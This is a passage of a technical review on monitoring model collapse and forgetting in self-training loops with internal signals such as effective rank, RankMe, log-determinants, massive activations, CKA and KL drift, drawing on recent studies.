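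In many networks, eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their position in the list, and the decay exponent $\alpha$ measures how steeply they fall. According to Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, the exponent's inventors argued that representations are best when $\alpha$ is near 1, so a change in either direction can be bad. The estimate depends heavily on which eigenvalues are included in the fit. In the example, the first two give 2.0, all four give 3.68 and the last three give 4.86. Arputharaj and colleagues always fit from the tenth eigenvalue to nine-tenths of the way down the list. A collapsed spectrum may not follow a power law, which makes the exponent least trustworthy when there is a collapse to detect.

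Stable rank computed on centred data is also called "NE Sum". Wang uses "effective rank" for the formula based on eigenvalues, while De Melo Costa and colleagues use it for the one based on singular values. A reported effective rank of 100 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and whether the data were centred.

### An effective rank of 1.06 in an undamaged model

Wang compared the two formulas on Qwen3-0.6B exactly as its developers released it, with no further training.

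| Layer | Token vectors | Strongest direction's share of variance | Covariance effective rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | as produced | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
| 14 | rescaled to equal length | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
| Last | as produced | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
| Last | rescaled to equal length | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

A covariance effective rank of 1.06 out of 1,024 looks like collapse, but the model works normally. Once a single direction holds 99.5 per cent of the variance, the covariance effective rank has to lie between 1.03 and 1.07, whatever the other 1,023 directions do. The lower value would mean that all the remaining variance sat in one direction, and the upper value that it was spread perfectly evenly. No alarm threshold could work in so narrow a range. For centred RankMe the same two extremes are about 1.3 and 227, so it can still register change. (Centring hardly matters at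 this layer, where it moves RankMe from 120 to 121.)

The dominant direction comes from massive activations, a very few values in the hidden states that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations appear in two fixed dimensions, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual criterion, that the largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

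These values barely depend on the input, and the model relies on them as constant offsets. Setting them to zero severely harms its performance, but replacing them with their averages does little damage. They also draw attention, the mechanism by which one token uses information from others, to the tokens that carry them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their appearance in Qwen3-4B, a larger relative of Wang's model, to one layer. After it, the affected token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction across all inputs and later layers.

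Centring can't remove massive activations, even though they are so constant, because only a few tokens have them. If one token in each of Wang's 256 passages has a massive activation, these tokens make up less than 1 per cent of the rows. They would still account for 99.5 per cent of the variance if their vectors were about 150 times as long as an ordinary token's typical distance from the average. Giving all vectors equal length gives these tokens the same influence as any others, and the covariance effective rank at layer 14 recovers to 309.

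RankMe also rises with this rescaling, from 120 to 718. Its raw value at layer 14 is therefore usable but compressed, and it could shift if training changed only the size of the massive activations. At the last layer the rescaling makes almost no difference, because the model has already done something similar. Wang regards any variation reported for the covariance effective rank on raw middle-layer states as an artefact. That conclusion rests on measurements of one small model, but the arithmetic applies wherever one direction dominates this much. Checking the strongest direction's share of variance is a simple way to detect the problem before trusting a reading.

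### How many vectors a reading needs

A finite probe set makes the effective rank look smaller than it would be with unlimited inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, work out this bias for the participation ratio. Its denominator, $\sum\lambda_k^2$, equals the average of $(z_i\cdot z_j)^2$ over pairs of independent, centred vectors. The ordinary calculation averages over all pairs in the sample, including each vector paired with itself. Those self-pairs are only a fraction $1/N$ of the total, but a vector overlaps perfectly with itself, so they inflate the denominator. For vectors of equal length the result is

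$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}.$$

Chun and colleagues include a further term for recordings that cover only some of the neurons, as in brain research. A monitor that reads every dimension of a layer does not need this term.

Even when every checkpoint uses the same probe set, the bias makes changes between checkpoints look smaller than they are. Suppose the true participation ratio halves from 400 to 200. With 256 pooled vectors, the measured value falls from 156 to 112, a drop of only 28 per cent. With 31,000 vectors, it falls from 395 to 199.

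Chun and colleagues propose correcting the estimate by averaging only over distinct inputs, with matching adjustments for the mean. A slight bias remains because the estimate is a ratio. They tested the estimator on brain recordings and a large language model, and report that it no longer depended on the sample size. The derivation assumes that inputs are independent, but tokens from the same passage are not. Wang's 31,000 tokens are therefore probably equivalent to fewer than 31,000 independent vectors, and adding passages should help more than lengthening the existing ones.

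RankMe and the covariance effective rank are also sensitive to sample size, so the working rule is to use many more vectors than dimensions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) found in *RankMe* that 25,600 images were enough for 2,048-dimensional embeddings, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Wang's ratio is about 30 to 1.

The log-determinant is finite only if there are more vectors than dimensions. Otherwise, at least one eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Even with enough vectors, some directions may have no variance, so Wang checks at every measurement that the matrix has full rank.

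### Making the log-determinant usable

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, build a monitor for recursive training around the log-determinant. They apply it to generated texts, which an outside encoder turns into vectors $v_j$ of $m = 384$ dimensions, but the same algebra works for hidden states. They start from the Gram matrix, which is like a covariance matrix without the centring or the division by the number of vectors $n$:

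$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j v_j^T, \qquad U = \ln\det(G + \delta I) - m\ln n.$$

The term $m \ln n$ corrects for the number of texts. Each additional vector adds to $G$, so doubling the number of texts doubles each eigenvalue on average and raises the log-determinant by $384 \ln 2$, about 266, even if the texts are no more varied.

Adding the shift $\delta = 0.001$ to every eigenvalue keeps the log-determinant from falling to minus infinity if a direction vanishes. In the four-value example, losing a weak direction would lower it from 7.82 to 0.92. Because $\delta$ determines the size of this drop, it has to stay the same throughout a run. Even with the shift, halving an eigenvalue lowers the log-determinant by 0.69, whether that eigenvalue holds most of the variance or almost none.

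Large corpora contain more text than anyone wants to embed, so Gu and colleagues estimate the log-determinant of the whole from a sample of $n_A$ vectors. One method assumes nothing about the rest. Reading more vectors can only increase the determinant, and Weyl's inequality limits how much, which gives

$$\det G_A \;\le\; \det G \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\lambda_i(G_A) + \beta\bigr),$$

where $G_A$ comes from the sample and $\beta$ is the largest eigenvalue of the unread part. Since $\beta$ is unknown, they substitute the worst case, the number of unread vectors multiplied by the largest squared length a vector can have. The upper bound is very loose for stretched clouds. With half the vectors unread, a direction with a hundredth of the largest variance inflates it by a factor of about 50 even if $\beta$ is known exactly, and 384 dimensions can contain many such directions. As a result,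 this bound can stay almost still while the cloud contracts.

The other method assumes that the sample and the unread vectors come independently from one distribution. Then

$$\ln\det G \approx \ln\det G_A + m\ln\frac{n}{n_A},$$

with a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{1/n_A - 1/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $v^TC^{-1}v$ and $C$ is the average of $vv^T$. For a very large corpus, precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. If the vectors were Gaussian with mean zero, $\sigma$ would be about 28, and a sample of 1,000 would give a 95 per cent interval of about ±1.7.

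That interval is far too optimistic at this sample size. It is derived for a sample that grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed, and 1,000 vectors in 384 dimensions are far from that limit. The expected log-determinant of a Gaussian sample's covariance falls below the true value by an amount that depends on the sample size, given by the same digamma formula that describes how a refitted Gaussian shrinks. The shortfall is about 86 with 1,000 vectors and still about 7 with 10,000. Switching from 1,000 vectors to 10,000 between checkpoints would add about 78 to the corrected reading even if the texts did not change.

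Using the same number of vectors for every measurement remedies this. For Gaussian vectors, the shortfall does not depend on the shape of the cloud, so it cancels when the monitor subtracts the reading at the starting checkpoint. Gu and colleagues fix the sample size within a run and report changes from the start, so their results avoid most of this error.

### What a high rank is evidence for

Garrido and colleagues introduced RankMe for a different problem, choosing between image models when no labels are available. They took the formula from Roy and Vetterli's 2007 paper on effective rank. They justified it with Cover's theorem, which implies that points are easier to separate with a linear rule when they occupy more dimensions. They trained 110 ResNet-50 models with five self-supervised methods and compared RankMe with accuracy on 11 image datasets. For models trained with the same method,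 a higher rank generally went with higher accuracy. Accuracy was only slightly lower when they chose training settings by RankMe instead of by labels.

They also state that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. With one method, the network with the highest rank was not the most accurate on a dataset of car models, and a few full-rank networks were degenerate. They advise against comparing ranks across methods, because other things also affect performance.

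Arputharaj and colleagues later tested RankMe and six other label-free measures on 260 vision models and six datasets. Garrido and colleagues had used the output of the projector, a small network that sits on top of the model during training. Public models usually come without the projector, so Arputharaj and colleagues measured the layer beneath it. The best predictor of accuracy was intrinsic dimensionality, which is estimated from how far each point lies from its two nearest neighbours and is not a spectral measure. How well any measure worked, including intrinsic dimensionality, depended on the architecture and the training objective.

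One of their results shows that a spectral measure can seem informative largely because of the classifier used to test it. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value correlated with accuracy when they used a linear classifier. The correlation vanished with a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it had come mostly from numerical difficulties in fitting the linear one. They suspect that effective rank detects collapse reliably but captures quality less well, because it counts every high-variance direction, including those with no useful information.

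The evidence for using RankMe to monitor a self-training loop is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids the problem of different architectures, but Garrido and colleagues compared separately trained image models and didn't follow a working model as it got worse. They also measured a part of the network that language models don't have. A low rank might still be a reason to investigate a checkpoint, but a checkpoint could be unhealthy even if its rank is normal.

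### Why a low rank does not locate the damage

In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) prove that a fall in the last layer's rank doesn't imply that the layers before it have lost information, at least in a simplified network whose layers are plain matrix multiplications.

The cause of low variance in hidden states cannot be determined from their spectrum alone. Suppose a layer receives vectors with variance 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another. An output that applies a weight of 0.05 to the wide direction has variance $0.05^2 \times 4 = 0.01$. An output that applies a weight of 1 to the narrow direction also has variance 0.01. Only the first weight has shrunk, but the output's spectrum is the same in both cases. Low variance can also arise when two successive full-rank weight matrices are poorly aligned, so that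 the second relies on combinations the first hardly produces, or when the input had little variety to begin with. Manna and colleagues call collapse "unidentifiable" for this reason.

Their experiments with real image networks support this. When they trained a ResNet encoder without a projector, the eigenvalues of its final layer dropped sharply, while those of the layer before stayed almost the same as in a network with a projector. On a 100-class image dataset, constraining the weights of only the final layer raised accuracy from 45.8 to 46.8 per cent, while applying a similar constraint to the whole encoder lowered it to 44.7 per cent. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the problem being confined to the final layer.

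Measuring effective rank at several layers helps somewhat in locating where a collapse begins. In a purely linear network, a direction that has completely disappeared can't come back in a later layer, so the first layer with a reduced rank is the natural place to start looking. Real networks have nonlinear steps, and language models also add each layer's input to its output, which lets information bypass a layer, so effective rank can be low at one layer and higher at a later one. In Wang's undamaged model, the covariance effective rank of the raw hidden states is 1.06 at layer 14 and 193 at the last layer.

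## Measuring embedding spread and drift from a reference model

Effective rank computed on centred hidden states does not change if the whole cloud of states shrinks evenly or moves. Embedding spread, meaning how far apart the representations of different inputs lie, falls when the cloud shrinks. Drift measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, the fixed checkpoint from before self-training began. Researchers have reached different answers on whether drift predicts forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before its latest training, depending on where they measured drift and on which inputs.

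### Spread and overall scale

Total variance is the most direct measure of spread. It can fall almost to zero without changing the covariance effective rank if all the points shrink toward their mean by the same factor. For example, moving the four points of the earlier example so that their mean is (3, 3) gives (5, 4), (4, 5), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their total variance is still 5. If training then pulls each point nine-tenths of the way towards the mean, total variance drops to 0.05. Both eigenvalues fall by the same factor of 100, so their ratio stays at 9 to 1 and the effective rank stays at 1.38.

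Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two hidden states, averaged over all pairs of different inputs. In the example, it rises from 0.92 to 0.9996 as the cloud shrinks, but only because the cloud's mean is away from the origin. If the mean were at the origin, the same shrinkage would not change any of the angles.

Cosine similarity therefore picks up variation relative to whatever all the inputs have in common. *SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the share of the vectors' average squared length that comes from differences between inputs. In the example, that share falls from 22 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The paper studies models that learn simulated control tasks by predicting their own representations. After one epoch of ordinary training, the share in the encoder was only 3 to 5 per cent, although the encoder's effective rank was about 15.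 The network subtracted the shared part before computing the loss, so nothing in training penalised it. Adding a penalty on the encoder itself raised the share to about 99 per cent and the effective rank to about 53.

### Spread after normalisation

Once a monitor has rescaled every token vector to a squared length of $d$, as Wang notes, total variance and mean cosine similarity $s$ carry exactly the same information. To see why, add up the dot products of all $N^2$ pairs, including each vector with itself. The sum is $N^2\|\bar z\|^2$. The self-pairs contribute $Nd$ and the other pairs $N(N-1)ds$, so

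$$\|\bar z\|^2=\frac{d\,[1+(N-1)s]}{N}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}C=\frac{N}{N-1}\bigl(d-\|\bar z\|^2\bigr)=d(1-s).$$

The covariance here divides by $N-1$. In Wang's healthy runs, $s$ ended at 0.394 on average, which implies a total variance of about 620 out of a possible 1,024. Since $s$ determines the total variance, a change in both is only one piece of evidence. The identity also saves computation, because $s$ can be calculated from the mean vector alone, without comparing the roughly 480 million pairs of Wang's 31,000 token vectors.

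An average over pairs can hide a good deal. Suppose four unit vectors point north, north, south and south, and four others point north, east, south and west. Mean cosine similarity is −1/3 for both sets, yet the first set has lost every distinction except one. Uniformity, which Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola introduced in 2020, separates the two. For unit vectors $u_i$ it is

$$\ln\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}e^{-2\|u_i-u_j\|^2}.$$

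A pair of identical vectors contributes 1 to the sum and a pair at right angles contributes only $e^{-4}$, so near-duplicates dominate the sum. The measure is 0 when all vectors coincide and about −4 when many vectors cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly. It is −1.10 for the north–south set and −4.40 for the compass set. Effective rank also distinguishes the two sets, with values of 1 and 2, but uniformity would still change if inputs merged into tight clusters that together pointed in many directions.

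### Drift in weights, hidden states and predictions

A monitor can measure drift in the weights without running any input through the model. For each layer it computes

$$\frac{\|W_t-W_0\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F},$$

where $W_0$ is the reference model's weight matrix, $W_t$ the current one, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a LoRA adapter, $W_t-W_0$ is the product of the two thin matrices times the adapter's scaling factor. *RAFT*, a method for fine-tuning language models on specialised fields, gives an idea of typical sizes. On a 3-billion-parameter model, *RAFT* (2026) reports an average relative distance of 0.0524 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0458 with its own method, and offers the smaller figure as supporting evidence that the method preserves more.

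Drift in hidden states requires a probe set. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, uses the relative root-mean-square distance between the new vectors $z_i'$ and the reference vectors $z_i$ for the same inputs:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i\|z_i'-z_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|z_i\|^2}}.$$

For a single vector, $r^2$ splits exactly into a change of length and a change of direction. If the new vector is $a$ times as long and has cosine $c$ with the old one,

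$$r^2=(a-1)^2+2a(1-c).$$

Wu trained a 48-layer language model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, and compared three places to store the new knowledge: a built-in lookup table for short token sequences, one LoRA adapter trained throughout, and a new adapter for each language that was then merged into the weights. On general maths and code texts, changes in vector direction accounted for more than 96 per cent of the squared drift in every case, so a monitor that tracked only vector length would have missed nearly all of it.

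Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between inputs instead of the vectors themselves. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the usual formula. For centred tables of hidden states $X$ and $Y$ from two checkpoints,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle XX^T,\,YY^T\rangle_F}{\|XX^T\|_F\,\|YY^T\|_F}.$$

$XX^T$ contains the dot product of the hidden states for every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the model's dot products and the reference model's. It equals 1 if one cloud of hidden states is a rotated, shifted or evenly rescaled copy of the other. Rotating every centred hidden state by 90 degrees gives a drift $r$ of 141 per cent but a CKA of 1. Shrinking the cloud evenly towards its mean also gives a CKA of 1, so CKA, like effective rank, does not detect even shrinkage.

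A measure can ignore rotation of the hidden states if later layers adapt to it, because the network then loses nothing. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports that much of the movement in its image networks roughly preserved the geometry of the probe set, except in the earliest stage of the network. Wu's model had a frozen output layer, so a rotation would have changed its predictions. The two measures also ranked Wu's methods differently. On maths texts, the merged adapters had a lower CKA than the shared adapter (0.13 against 0.37), although their hidden states had moved less (64 against 97 per cent).

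Drift in predictions is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over positions in the probe texts. The forward version puts the reference model $p_0$ first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_t)=\sum_v p_0(v)\ln\frac{p_0(v)}{p_t(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The order matters in a loop that loses rare cases. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and self-training moves them to 0.99 and 0.01. Forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. As the second token vanishes, forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse never exceeds 0.69.

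KL divergence also limits how much a task score can change. *TMS* (2026) proves that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the expected score changes by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|p_0)}$. This KL is measured over whole answers, so it adds up over tokens. A 100-token answer with a KL of 0.005 per token reaches 0.5, where the bound equals 1 and no longer rules out any change. The bound applies only to the prompts on which the KL was measured.

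### When only one of them moves

Weights, hidden states and predictions can each change while the other two stay the same or nearly so.

| Change to the model | Weight drift | Hidden-state drift | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 10 a matrix whose output goes straight into a normalisation layer | 900% | 0 after that layer | 0 |
| Add 0.01 to one weight that multiplies an input of 1,000; later layers ignore the result | 0.03% | 33% | 0 |
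| Add 5 to the output bias of a token with probability 1% | almost 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the normalisation layer cancels the factor of 10, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. A monitor that read the hidden states just before that layer would measure them as ten times as long. The second row assumes that the weight matrix has norm 30 and the hidden state has length 30, so a shift of 10 in one coordinate is a third of the length. An input of 1,000 is extreme, but massive activations can be that large. In the third row, the extra 5 multiplies the token's odds by about 148 and raises its probability from 1 to 60 per cent.

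Hidden states on a fixed input can change only if some weight changes, which is why the second row needs a small weight change. But a layer's hidden states can change while its own weights stay fixed, if weights earlier in the network change. Training changed only Wu's lookup table, which feeds in at the second layer, yet the hidden states for maths texts moved by 4 per cent at layer 12 and 36 per cent at layer 48. Weight drift per layer therefore shows where training changed the weights, which may be far from where the effects are largest.

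Two models can make the same predictions and still have different hidden states. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves this for machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples. An unlearned model's outputs can agree perfectly with those of a model retrained without the examples while its representations differ.

### Drift between generations and drift from the start

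In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang measures movement from one generation to the next instead of distance from a reference. Let $m_g$ be the average hidden state over the whole probe set at generation $g$. Then

$$S_g=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=0}^{W-1}\frac{\|m_{g-k}-m_{g-k-1}\|^2}{\|m_{g-k-1}\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $W$ is the number of generations to average over and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Zhang treats a fall in $S_g$ as a sign of hidden contraction, but the alarm uses it only as a fallback when entropy is unclear.

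Averaging first can hide a collapse. If the four points around (3, 3) all collapse onto (3, 3) in one generation, total variance falls from 5 to 0, but the average does not move, so that generation adds nothing to $S_g$, just as if the model had not changed. Wu's $r$, which compares each input with itself before averaging, gives 47 per cent.

$S_g$ also falls when a healthy model converges. If each generation closes half of the remaining distance to a good, stable solution, each squared step is about a quarter of the one before. The formula can't distinguish this from convergence to a collapsed state. The interpretation of $S_g$ also depends on whether each generation continues from the previous weights or starts again from the original model.

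A monitor of drift from the reference would raise its alarm when drift grows, which is the opposite of Zhang's rule. Both alarms can be right about the same run at different times, since a model may move a long way and then stop. Recording both distances resolves some of the ambiguity:

| State of the model | Drift since last generation | Drift from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and settled | near zero | level, often modest |
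| Collapsed and settled | near zero | level, often large |
| Moving steadily away | steady | growing |
| Moving back and forth | steady | level |

The first two rows still differ only in degree, so a measure of spread or rank has to separate them.

Drift from the reference depends on the directions of the steps as well as their sizes. Ten steps of 2 per cent each add up to 20 per cent if they point the same way, 6.3 per cent if they are at right angles, and nothing if each reverses the one before. Wu measured how much the steps reinforced or cancelled one another by dividing the squared drift from the reference by the sum of the squared steps. This ratio is 1 when the steps neither reinforce nor cancel overall. On maths texts it was 0.56 for the shared adapter and 0.15 for the lookup table. Updates to the table kept changing the hidden states, but drift from the reference stayed between 21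 and 26 per cent through all seven languages.

### Which drift predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared nine measures of change on the same training runs. They trained a small three-layer network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture, so many different output distributions solved the task. They fine-tuned with two versions of reinforcement learning and with three sets of labels, which gave about 500 models per method, including mid-training checkpoints. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table gives the share of variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic fit to each measure ($R^2$).

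| Where the change occurs | Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Predictions | Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Predictions | Total variation | 0.80 |
| Predictions | Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Weights | Spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights | Euclidean distance weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights | Sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Hidden states | Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
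| Hidden states | Sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

They measured KL on the new task, so the prediction required no data from the old task. They also tested the relationship by constructing labels that solved the new task with the smallest possible KL. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the fit for forward KL was weaker, at 0.71. The figures for weights and hidden states come only from the small network.

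The low scores for hidden states apply to plain distances. In a separate test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Shenfeld and colleagues measured similarity to the original model with a version of CKA that compares only near neighbours. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which caused more forgetting at similar accuracy on the new task. They did not include this version of CKA in the nine-way comparison.

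Later tests of KL gave mixed results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across models, methods and tasks. One of its conditions resembles a single generation of self-training, in which a model generates answers, a checker removes the wrong ones and the model trains on the rest. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, KL was 3.0 and average accuracy on other tasks fell by 14.0 points. Training on a larger model's answers gave a higher KL, 9.2, but a smaller fall, 11.9 points. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method with the lower KL also caused more forgetting. When the model regenerated its data at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing.

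KL also depends heavily on the task. In the same experiments, the Llama model had a KL of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game and lost no performance on other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on instruction following, its KL was lower, at 61.1, but it lost 26.2 points on other tasks. A KL threshold learned on one task may therefore be useless on another.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each comparison used only six models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL tracked forgetting when training made random changes to the weights and kept those that helped. It found no association under GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and suggests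 that GRPO's explicit KL penalty explains the difference.

Acting on drift can reverse its correlation with forgetting. In *CRAFT* (2026), forgetting fell as KL rose (rank correlation −0.65 over 11 tasks), because the method gives less weight to high-KL updates when it merges them into the shared model. *CRAFT* measured KL before the merge, so the readings described updates that the final model only partly contained.

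Hidden states tracked retained accuracy much better in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026). Xia fine-tuned CLIP, which matches pictures to text, on satellite images or pet breeds in 48 runs, and measured how much of its original accuracy on a 100-class image test survived. The probe set was about 200 unlabelled pictures from the new task. CKA between the hidden states of the fine-tuned and original models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with retained accuracy, and was already as informative after the first of six epochs. The absolute correlations were 0.92 for cosine distance between output embeddings and 0.84 for weight change. There were too few runs to show that CKA was reliably better than the other two measures.

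Learning rate probably explains part of these high correlations, since in most of Xia's groups a higher rate increased both drift and forgetting. Weight change was misleading when runs updated different parts of the network. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than training the whole encoder at a lower one, but it retained 84 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 22 per cent for the whole encoder. Neither Xia nor Shenfeld and colleagues compared CKA with KL on the same runs, so their results do not establish which is the better predictor.

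*The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports correlations above 0.9 between accuracy loss and three kinds of geometric drift in 15 language models. The damage came from Gaussian noise, however, which a researcher can increase step by step so that drift and accuracy loss rise together. Training can move hidden states a long way without harm. In Wu's experiment, the shared adapter moved the hidden states for maths texts by 97 per cent while the loss on the reference solutions fell. Some drift may reflect a new answer format. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a cosine drift of about 11 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning and 5 per cent under self-distillation, and attributes that 5 per cent to learning the format, with no link to forgetting.

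The choice of probe inputs may matter as much as the choice of measure. In Wu's model, forgetting of each language followed the drift on that language's own inputs since the model had learned it, with a rank correlation of 0.85. In a second model, Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.71. Drift on general texts was a poor guide to forgetting. The lookup table moved maths texts far less than the shared adapter did (26 against 97 per cent), but the average loss on earlier languages rose by about 0.30 with both. These results, from one training run per method, suggest that a probe set for a self-training loop should include the rare inputs that the loop is most likely to lose, because drift averaged over ordinary text can stay small while those inputs change.

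## When internal signals and model quality disagree

Outside self-supervised vision, effective rank often doesn't fall when a model gets worse. It can fall while a model improves, rise while the model deteriorates, or collapse without stopping the model from learning. In one experiment, most label-free signals improved while an encoder lost part of what it had learned. People who monitor effective rank still usually assume that it falls as a model gets worse, an assumption Wang traces to self-supervised vision, where models typically fail by losing rank.

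### Rank changes in healthy training

A language model's effective rank rises and falls considerably during ordinary pretraining. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed public checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran 15,000 web texts through the checkpoints and took the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each text. They call their measure RankMe, but it is the covariance effective rank because they compute it from covariance eigenvalues.

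The rank dropped quickly while the learning rate was still ramping up, then grew two- to threefold, and later declined as variance concentrated in the strongest directions. Training loss fell almost steadily throughout, so an alarm on falling rank could have fired twice in a healthy run. During the expansion, the models' predictions came to match how often short word sequences occur in the training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose mostly during the later decline.

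Li and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a toy model with linear features, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and there were fewer hidden dimensions than tokens. When either condition was missing, the rank grew and then levelled off. With both in place, common tokens separate first, and the hidden states spread out. Rare tokens separate later, when no unused directions remain, so training encodes them mainly along directions that are already strong. This makes the spectrum more uneven and lowers the rank. The rank therefore falls in this toy model as the network learns rare tokens, whereas in model collapse it would fall as the network forgets them.

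Weak directions in a model's hidden states still affect its accuracy after compression. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B's hidden states, accuracy on a science quiz fell from 83.8 to 22.5 per cent. Removing the strongest directions instead had little effect.

Later training stages move the rank in different directions. Li and colleagues tracked it through three stages of training Tülu-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. The rank rose steadily during both supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.

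Whether this last stage improved the model depends on the number of attempts allowed. On competition maths, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning solved more problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions. The falling rank coincided with this loss of variety, but the run would look healthy to anyone who counted only the first few attempts.

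A rising rank did not reliably indicate a better model either. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one collection of assistant conversations. Checkpoints with longer pretraining and higher rank reached a lower loss on that collection but a higher loss on a related one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that all these findings are correlations.

Reinforcement learning does not always compress a model's representations, either. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 hard maths problems and measured the effective rank of the hidden states within each answer. Both models improved, but the rank rose in Qwen and fell in Llama. The Llama result agrees with that of Li and colleagues, whose Tülu model is built on Llama. Wrong answers often had a higher rank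 than right ones. When Huang and colleagues averaged each answer's hidden states into one vector and measured the rank across the whole validation set, the rank tended to rise with the validation score.

These readings come from the models' own answers rather than a fixed probe set, so they mix changes in the model with changes in what it writes, including answer length.

Differences in rank between separately trained models are also hard to interpret, because training settings affect rank and quality in different ways. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 language models of 4 to 75 million parameters. They measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the final weight matrix, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token. They call this rank "predictive but not deterministic" of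 performance. The best models usually had a high rank, but models of 28 million parameters with nearly the same loss had ranks from 40 to 80 per cent of the maximum, and at 4 million parameters the range was 10 to 80 per cent.

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | improves, then worsens |
| Stronger weight decay, which shrinks weights during training | rises | worsens in the smallest models; a moderate amount helps larger ones |
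| Ending at 10% of the peak learning rate instead of 0–1% | rises | worsens |
| More training text | rises | improves |

All four changes raise the rank, but only the last one reliably improves the model. Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids most of this confusion. But if engineers change the batch size or the learning-rate schedule between generations, that alone may affect the rank.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested an earlier claim, based on Pythia models, that low rank makes small models deteriorate late in pretraining. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training as its rank dropped sharply. An OLMo-style model with almost the same design and training showed neither change. Another, trained on less text in smaller batches, ended with a much lower rank but no rise in loss. Low rank alone therefore cannot explain the deterioration. Rank fell abruptly in Pythia but gradually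 in the low-rank OLMo model, so the speed of a fall may be more informative than its size, although so few models provide only weak evidence for this.

Rank did reveal one weakness that was not visible in the ordinary loss. Some of the 4-million-parameter models had a good loss but an extremely low rank, and their performance dropped severely after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. Kulkarni and colleagues found the link between low rank and this fragility clearest in the smallest models. They also measured last-layer hidden states, whose rank varied less than that of the unembedding matrix and predicted performance no better.

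### Damage that raises the rank

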